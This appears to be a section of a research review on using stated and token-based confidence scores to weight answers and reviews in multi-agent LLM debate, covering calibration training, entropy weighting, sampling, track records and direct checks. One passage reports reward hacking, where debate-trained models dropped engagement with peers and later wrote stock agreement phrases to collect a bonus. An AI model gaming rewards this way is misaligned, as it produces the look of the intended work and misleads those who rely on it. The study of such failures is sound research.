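Much of the improvement in win rates could also come from learning which model is better. On MMLU, Llama alone answered 114 more of the 2,000 questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini. If that lead held in the first round of the debates with Platt-scaled scores, Llama was right in about 237 of the 359 disagreements counted there. Always choosing Llama's answer would then have given a win rate of 66%, close to the 69% for Platt-scaled scores. The same estimate for all eight rows averages 65%, compared with 51% for raw stated scores and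 72% for Platt-scaled ones. About two thirds of the improvement may therefore require no knowledge of the particular question.

In one debate that Lin and Hooi print, the argument and the scores favour the same answer. The question is which crops people grew at Yangshao sites in Neolithic China. GPT-4o-mini answers beans, millet and maize, with a score of 71. Llama answers millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and points out that maize came from the Americas much later. GPT-4o-mini switches, citing both the scores and the point about maize, though the latter alone would have been reason enough. In the last round, it cites a score of 92 for Llama, but the earlier rounds show only 85 and 84.

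Later evidence is less favourable. Elahi and colleagues tested their own version of ConfMAD on pairs of smaller open models, and its results with stated scores were within one point of plain debate on all five benchmarks. They took plain debate's answer from the agent that had done better on separate questions, so no coin flips lowered its score. Lin and Hooi also found a smaller benefit with three agents than with two, perhaps partly because three agents tie less often.

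### Training both the sender and the receiver

Correcting a score does not teach the agent that receives it how to use it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both to give accurate scores and to use the scores they receive. The researchers then ran five-round debates among five copies of the same model, with confidence scored from 0 to 10.

The first stage taught the models to state better scores. It began with 5,000 examples whose target scores came from the agreement among repeated answers. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 difficult questions followed, in which the model produced eight replies to each prompt and training made the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a score was proportional to

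z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

where w is the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 0.9 earns −0.11 if the answer is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when w = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another.

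The second stage trained the models on single turns of debate, in which they read their peers' answers, reasons and scores before revising their own answers. The reward now depended on both a correct final answer and a well-judged confidence score. Models got no direct reward for using their peers' scores, but doing so could earn them more if it helped them answer correctly.

The models stopped engaging with their peers' reasoning and scores and wrote only a final answer. This is reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing what the designers intended. The fix was a bonus for phrases such as "I agree", "convinced" and "skeptical". The listed weights were 10 for a right answer, 5 for engagement and 3 for confidence, so the phrases could count for more than the calibration. A model can write "I agree" without having considered its peers' reasoning, so the bonus restores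 the appearance of discussion but doesn't establish that the agents use the scores.

The first stage improved the scores. On a difficult set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.257 to 0.167 for Llama and from 0.217 to 0.153 for Qwen. AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.763 for Llama and from 0.576 to 0.754 for Qwen.

The effect on debates was smaller. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. For a "diverse start", the researchers sampled ten first answers and kept five that included as many different answers as possible.

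| Method | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Diverse start, no training | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Diverse start, training without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Diverse start, confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Confidence training beat a majority vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The last two rows are the fairest test of the confidence reward because both have a diverse start. The reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The confidence-trained models scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark and 0.1 points lower in the other, so a small real benefit is likely.

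The source of the benefit is harder to identify. No group in the experiment shared untrained scores, so the results can't show whether the scores needed training or would have helped anyway. The confidence-trained models also went through an extra stage, which by itself raised their accuracy on the difficult questions by about one point, similar to the gain in the debates.

### Rewarding calibration without rewarding wrong answers

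Rewarding good scores can in principle encourage bad answers. A model that deliberately writes nonsense and states zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, showed how to remove this incentive. Their method, called RLCR, uses the reward

z − (q − z)²

where q is the stated confidence and z again marks a right answer. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 0.9 earns −0.81. If a model states its true chance of success, p, the squared term costs p(1 − p) on average, so the expected reward is

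p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the model always does better with an answer that is more likely to be right.

The logarithmic formula lacks this guarantee. If its score is added to one point for a right answer, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, which is more. The problem was probably minor in the debate training, where the reward for a right answer had more than three times the weight of the confidence reward.

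Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence to answer. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, gave an accuracy of 63.0%, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave 62.1%, 0.03 and 0.69. The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a score, but the reward improved calibration more than the analysis did. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without any analysis.

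When the RLCR model gave several answers to the same question, a vote weighted by its scores was more accurate than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven datasets. This test is closer to what a group of agents needs than a test on single answers. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in all the different answers it gives should add up to no more than 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA, but they were often higher on other tasks because the model gave high scores to answers that contradicted each other. Two copies of the model in a debate could likewise both give high scores to conflicting answers.

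*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

### The need for low scores in training

Reinforcement learning can reward only the scores that a model outputs during training. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength with which training pushes a model towards or away from a score is proportional to how often the model already outputs it. A model that almost always outputs 95% will therefore be slow to learn that 40% would sometimes get a higher reward.

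Researchers trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR and found that its scores stayed concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They say that training improved calibration but not discrimination, although their results on mathematics are more encouraging, with AUROC rising from 0.72 before training to 0.82 afterwards.

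Cacioli ran into a related problem in a preregistered experiment, meaning that the plan and success criteria were recorded before the results came in. Cacioli wanted Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single reply, a confidence score that reflected how often it would be right over ten replies. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target score for each question ranged from 5% if every answer was wrong to 95% if every answer was right. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most frequent answer was right.

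That filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model learned to state high confidence on every question. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and under the plan, the project was to stop.

Cacioli then removed the filter and trained again, and AUROC rose to 0.774. With the targets shuffled among the questions it was 0.501, so the model had learned more than a new format. This second result was not part of the plan, and it comes from one small model and one training run. The scores would also make poor weights for choosing among peers, since nearly all of them were either 5% or 95%, and two agents that defended different answers at 95% would tie. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training.

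The debate researchers had similar trouble when they first tried confidence training on 12,000 ordinary questions. The models hardly learned because so many replies were right and had the maximum score. Training went better on a harder set, where the models were right about half the time.

Wang and colleagues propose a preparatory stage, CalibSFT, that supplies the missing low scores. Each answer's target score is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. Cacioli's targets depended only on the question, so they could not teach the model to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. CalibSFT also teaches the model to score wrong answers without teaching it to imitate their reasoning, the risk that Cacioli's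 filter was meant to avoid. When RLCR followed this stage, AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.86 and calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086, with no loss of accuracy.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Corrections such as Platt scaling may not transfer well between benchmarks. Before correction, Llama's stated scores had a calibration error of 15 points on MMLU and 69 on BIGGSM, so a correction fitted on MMLU would leave the BIGGSM scores far too high. Lin and Hooi fitted a new correction for each benchmark and did not test any of them on a different benchmark.

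Training has a better record. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used only 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Their method looks at the probability that the model gives to every possible score from 0 to 100, and penalises each score by its squared error:

loss = sum over scores i of (probability of i) × (z − i/100)²

If a model states 90% confidence in a wrong answer nine times out of ten and 10% otherwise, its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73. Training reduces this loss by making lower scores more likely.

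The table gives average AUROC on tasks that the training did not cover, with the untrained model for comparison.

| Training method and material | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR, mathematics | Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 |
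| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Cacioli's second run, trivia | Gemma 3 4B | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Every row improves, but none gets far above 0.7, even with easy and hard questions pooled. Calibration usually improves more than discrimination. For Qwen3 8B on new tasks, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.47 to 0.31, and CalibSFT followed by RLCR lowered it to 0.18.

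Two of the debate experiment's six benchmarks, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), were not used in training. With a diverse start, the confidence reward raised Qwen's score by 0.8 points on GPQA and 0.1 on ARC-Challenge, and Llama's by 0.2 and 2.2 points respectively. Three of the four gains are too small to mean much.

### Do they carry over to feedback?

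Nearly all of this work trains a model's confidence in its own answers. The closest test of peer feedback comes from Li and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to score GPT-4o's answers. Over five datasets, Llama's scores had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for the scores GPT-4o gave itself, and a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164. So a small model can learn to rate a stronger model's answers slightly better than the stronger model does. But three quarters of the improvement in AUROC came from StrategyQA, and the gain on the other four datasets was below 0.02.

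A score for another agent's answer is only part of a review. If Llama gives an answer 20%, a program can treat this as a verdict of "wrong" with 80% confidence, but the score does not show where the mistake is.

Training or correcting feedback confidence would require reviews that have been marked for correctness. Verdicts can be marked automatically against an answer key, but reasons can't, so a reviewer that rejects a wrong solution because of a mistake that isn't there would still be marked correct. A model trained only on verdicts could learn to give such a review a high score, and the solution's author might then change a correct step. People would have to check at least some of the explanations, as Xu and colleagues did for 1,200 reviews. ConfTuner needed only 2,000 examples to improve answer confidence, so a useful set of marked reviews might not have to be much larger than the one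 Xu and colleagues checked.

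## Do other signals give better weights than the stated number?

Instead of asking a model how sure it is, a program can read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, request the same work several times, look up how often the model has been right before, or check the disputed step. These signals differ in what they require and in how well they apply to a written review.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | What it measures in a review |
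|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | One line of output | Whatever the prompt asks about |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the model's words | Almost none | How predictable the wording is |
| Agreement across samples | The model's text | One more review per sample | Whether the same criticism recurs |
| Past accuracy | Earlier work with known results | Little, once the record exists | The reviewer more than the review |
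| Direct checking | A tool, a test or another reader | From almost nothing to a full new solution | The disputed step |

### Token probabilities

A common token-based measure is average entropy. Before writing each token, the model gives a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is

H = −sum of p ln p

The entropy of the model's token probabilities is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so measuring entropy takes little extra computation, but the probabilities aren't available for many closed models.

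In some tests of single models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. The most direct comparison on teams of agents slightly favours stated confidence. Elahi and colleagues tested both signals on the same 30 pairs of open models and the same five benchmarks. After calibration, the better single agent's Brier score averaged 0.214 with stated confidence and 0.218 with token probabilities, and stated confidence scored better on every benchmark. The answers were the same, so accuracy does not explain the difference. When the program used either signal to weight a vote, answer quality rose by 1.3 points over the better single agent.

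Elahi and colleagues asked for each stated score three times and averaged the results, so the scores in this comparison took more than one line of output. Averaging probably reduced ties, because it can produce values that a model would rarely state, such as 93.3 from readings of 90, 95 and 95. The tasks also had short answers with fixed labels, so the comparison does not cover written feedback.

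### Two ways to pass on a score

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) compared writing token-based scores in the receiver's prompt with using them to change how much attention the receiver pays to each peer's words.

In one of their examples, three agents calculate 17 + 16 × 3 + 24. One gets the correct answer, 89, with an uncertainty of 0.146. The others get 69.8 and 65, with uncertainties of 0.295 and 0.314. The program inverts each uncertainty, rescales the results to average 5 and rounds them, which gives scores of 7, 4 and 4 to put in the prompt. These scores are relative to the group, so they can't all cluster near the top of the scale as stated scores do. They no longer show whether the question is hard, but a receiver doesn't need to know that to choose between peers.

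The second method uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The program changes the weight w of each token in a reply to

w × m × (sum of w over all replies) / (sum of w × m over all replies)

where m is the inverse of the uncertainty of the agent that wrote the reply. The replies together keep the same total weight. If the three replies in the example began with equal shares, the right one would rise from 33% to 51% and the wrong ones would fall to 25% and 24%.

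A program could use stated scores as the multipliers, but scores of 9 and 10 would shift an even split only to 47% and 53%. The method also requires changing the receiver's code, so it works only with open models.

Yoffe and colleagues tested both methods in debates among three copies of a small model, with 100 questions per benchmark and five runs. They also tried a perfect signal based on the answer key. In the prompt, they gave right answers a 10 and wrong answers a 1. In the attention version, they multiplied the weights of wrong replies by 0.00001. The table gives average accuracy for the version that rescales attention to every reply, including the receiver's own.

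| Signal and method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 53 | 63 |
| Token entropy in the prompt | 54 | 63 |
| Token entropy through attention | 55 | 64 |
| Perfect signal in the prompt | 57 | 67 |
| Perfect signal through attention | 67 | 72 |

With real token entropy, neither method gained more than two points, which is within the margins of error. The perfect signal gained 14 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama through attention, but only 4 for each through the prompt. Better scores could help a lot, but these receivers lost much of the benefit when they read the scores as numbers. The prompt labelled the numbers as confidence values but did not explain how to use them. Newer models might follow them more closely.

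Yoffe and colleagues also estimate how accuracy depends on the quality of the signal. For Mistral, a 0.1 increase in AUROC is associated with a 5.9% relative gain in accuracy when the signal is applied through attention and 1.7% when it is given in the prompt. These estimates rest mainly on the contrast between real signals, whose AUROC averages about 0.62, and a perfect signal with an AUROC of 1, so they are a weak guide to how much a signal at 0.8 would help.

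When at least one agent is right, the perfect signal nearly removes the wrong replies from what the receiver sees. A program can do something similar with a closed model by leaving low-scored replies out of the prompt, but with an imperfect signal the program may leave out the right answer.

### Newer tests of token scores in debate

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested both the prompt method and this kind of filter in *Hear Both Sides*. For each of four small models, they ran debates among four copies of the model on six benchmarks. One version adds each reply's average token uncertainty to the prompt, and another keeps only the more confident half of the replies. Their own method, DAR, has another model select the replies that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and also shows uncertainty scores. The table gives average accuracy when every agent sees all the others.

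| Model | Plain debate (%) | Scores in the prompt (%) | Confident half only (%) | Vote without debate (%) | DAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.9 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 72.2 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 69.4 | 61.4 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Across the four models, adding scores to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. When each agent saw only some of the others, the gain was 0.8 points. Keeping only the more confident half lowered average accuracy by more than a point, mostly because of a large loss for Llama.

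DAR did best with every model, but the scores contributed little. When Nguyen and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points in four tests, within the variation between runs. Accuracy was also lower in all four tests when they told the filtering model to keep the most certain replies instead of the most divergent ones. A receiver may therefore gain more from seeing a different argument than from seeing how certain its author was.

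In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), each agent gives a probability for every option, and a program sets the agent's weight in proportion to e^(−H), where H is the entropy of those probabilities. An agent certain of one option gets four times the weight of one evenly split among four. The results were similar to those of the other aggregation rule in the study.

### Token probabilities in a written review

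The average probability of a review's words mainly measures how predictable the wording is. A sentence such as "every step is logical" is predictable whether or not it is true, while an objection to a specific fault in a specific step is less predictable. Weighting reviews by this average could therefore favour approvals over objections.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for the strengths of a student essay, and another criticised that argument. GPT-5-mini then rated both responses on how well they followed instructions, justified their claims and used evidence. It also flagged serious failures such as invented quotations. Through most of each response, the critic's words had a probability about 0.05 lower than the advocate's.

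Token probabilities were also less informative about the critic than about the advocate. Their average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.34 for the advocate and 0.18 for the critic. For detecting serious failures, the AUROC was 0.80 for the advocate and 0.63 for the critic. These figures may be too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many summaries of the probabilities and reported the strongest result for each measure.

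A companion paper by Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, breaks down the same results. For the critic, the spread of probabilities over the first three tokens best predicted the quality ratings. The review can't contain any criticism that early, so the measure may reflect how the critic opens its reply more than what it found.

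The ratings measure how good one model judges an argument to be, not whether the argument is correct. *The Confident Liar* also proposes tests on mathematics and factual questions, where correctness could be checked against an answer key, but its experiments cover only essays. It also did not collect stated confidence scores, so it cannot show whether they would have done better.

Lin and colleagues describe a token-based method that does measure belief in a claim. The model reads a question with a proposed answer, and its confidence score is the probability it gives to the word "True". To adapt this to feedback, a program could show the model a solution and an objection and ask whether the objection is right. That would take one more short model call per review and access to the token probabilities.

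### Agreement across repeated samples

A program that can read only a model's text output can ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence score. It must first group free-text answers by meaning, because differently worded replies can make the same claim. Yoffe and colleagues note that such methods generally beat token probabilities but require more computation.

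Weighting answers by how often they recur in extra samples amounts to a larger vote if the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt. Suppose two copies disagree, and of ten more samples, seven match the first copy's answer and three match the second's. The first copy gets the higher weight, but the program could have taken the majority answer from the samples without any debate. Sampling adds more when the agents are different models, or when a reviewer has seen something the solver has not.

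For a review, the program would have to sample several versions and count how often each criticism recurs. A criticism that appears in eight of ten versions is better evidence of a fault than one that appears in a single review with a confidence score of 8. In the 2023 peer review protocol, however, sampling each review ten times would raise the number of model calls from 12 to 66, not counting any calls to decide which criticisms match.

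Repeated sampling does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model usually misses an error like the one in the egg problem, more samples would only raise the score of its mistaken approval.

### A record of past accuracy

A reviewer's past accuracy is easy to use as a weight once someone has marked enough of its earlier work. If a reviewer was right in 70 of 100 marked reviews, the standard error of that estimate is about five percentage points. Past accuracy also works with closed models and does not depend on how they use a confidence scale. Lin and Hooi's debates suggest that knowing which model is better may provide much of the benefit of corrected stated scores.

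A reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading, though. If 75% of solutions are right, a reviewer that approves everything is right 75% of the time but provides no information. Lin and colleagues' general formula for combining votes avoids this problem by giving an approval the weight

ln(chance of approval if the solution is right / chance of approval if it is wrong)

A reviewer that always approves has a chance of 1 of approving a right solution and the same chance of approving a wrong one, so its weight is ln 1 = 0. Calculating the weight from its 75% accuracy would instead give ln 3, or about 1.1, even though its approvals don't help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. The program therefore needs separate records of how often each reviewer approves right and wrong solutions.

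An overall record gives the same weight to every approval by one reviewer. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, make it more specific by retrieving similar past debates. A peer's score is

sum of (similarity × past correctness) / sum of similarities

where similarity compares the peer's current reply with its reply in each past debate, and past correctness is 1 or 0. With similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, a peer that was right in the first and third debates scores 1.4 / 2.2 = 0.64. The prompt labels a peer "high confidence" above 0.55 and "low confidence" below 0.45, and adds no label in between.

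Jin and colleagues report that their system consistently outperforms single agents and other debate methods on four benchmarks, and that both the retrieved examples and the labels contribute to the gains. Their system also learns from the correct answers to past questions, which an ordinary vote does not use. In deployment, those answers could come from a verifier or running code.

The method of choosing past debates may inflate the scores. When agents disagree, it favours past debates in which the receiver ended up right. The receiver's peers were probably right more often in those debates too, so more of them would get the "high confidence" label just when the receiver has to choose between them.

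### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues compared ways of predicting whether an agent would complete a task. After every step, the agent stated its confidence in its latest action and its chance of eventual success. The researchers also multiplied together the agent's stated confidence in each action, and fitted a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. The tasks were factual questions that required searches (up to six steps) and simulated household chores (up to 50 steps). The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

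| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of action scores | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, questions | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, chores | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chores | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the household chores, counting steps worked better than asking the agent for its confidence, because failed attempts usually ran much longer than successful ones. Llama's stated chance of success was worse than random, as it tended to be higher in failed attempts. The product of action scores did better, but it almost always falls as the number of steps grows, so its advantage may also come largely from step count.

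Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a different result on the search questions. Its attempts were short and similar in length, so the step count was no better than chance at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Both kinds of stated confidence did significantly better, but the stated chance of success was still badly calibrated, with an error of 0.25.

These tests compare attempts at different tasks rather than peers answering the same question, but they suggest a standard for peer review. Before a team relies on stated scores, it should check that they give better weights than information it already has, such as which model wrote the review and how many others agree with it.

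The stated number is still practical for feedback because it takes one line, works with any model, and can refer to a single objection. Ordinary token probabilities reflect the wording, and a track record mostly reflects the reviewer. The results of Elahi and colleagues also suggest that the stated number need not discriminate less well than other signals, at least for answers. No published experiment appears to have compared all these signals on the same reviews.

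### Checking the disputed step

Agents can sometimes check an answer directly instead of relying on confidence scores. Lin and colleagues point out that a program can run code against tests, so no one has to estimate whether it works. A calculator can do the same for arithmetic. In the problem about the 250 books, 250 − 50 − 90 − 45 = 65, and 65 × $20 = $1,300. This calculation settles the dispute over agent C's $900 more reliably than the reviewers' scores of 7 and 10.

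A program can treat an imperfect check as one more vote. Suppose a check detects 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If it flags a step, the odds of an error rise by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18. If it finds nothing, they fall by a factor of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. In the earlier example with one critic at 0.9 and two approvals at 0.6, the odds were four to one that the solution was wrong. If the check found nothing, the odds would become about 2.4 to one that the solution was right. This assumes that the check's errors are independent of the reviewers' errors, which is more plausible for a calculator than for another copy of the same model.

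Checking also uses a review's content. Lin and colleagues cite research in which models fixed errors more reliably when told where the errors were than when they had to find them. A review that points to the right line can therefore be useful even if its explanation is wrong and its confidence score is uninformative.

However, the check has to be one that can catch the mistake. In the egg problem, a calculator would catch agent A's rounding but not its misreading of the question. Another agent could check the reading by answering a narrower question, such as whether the 10 eggs are in one basket or both. The conflict between the answers 9 and 30 could have prompted this check, though neither review would have.
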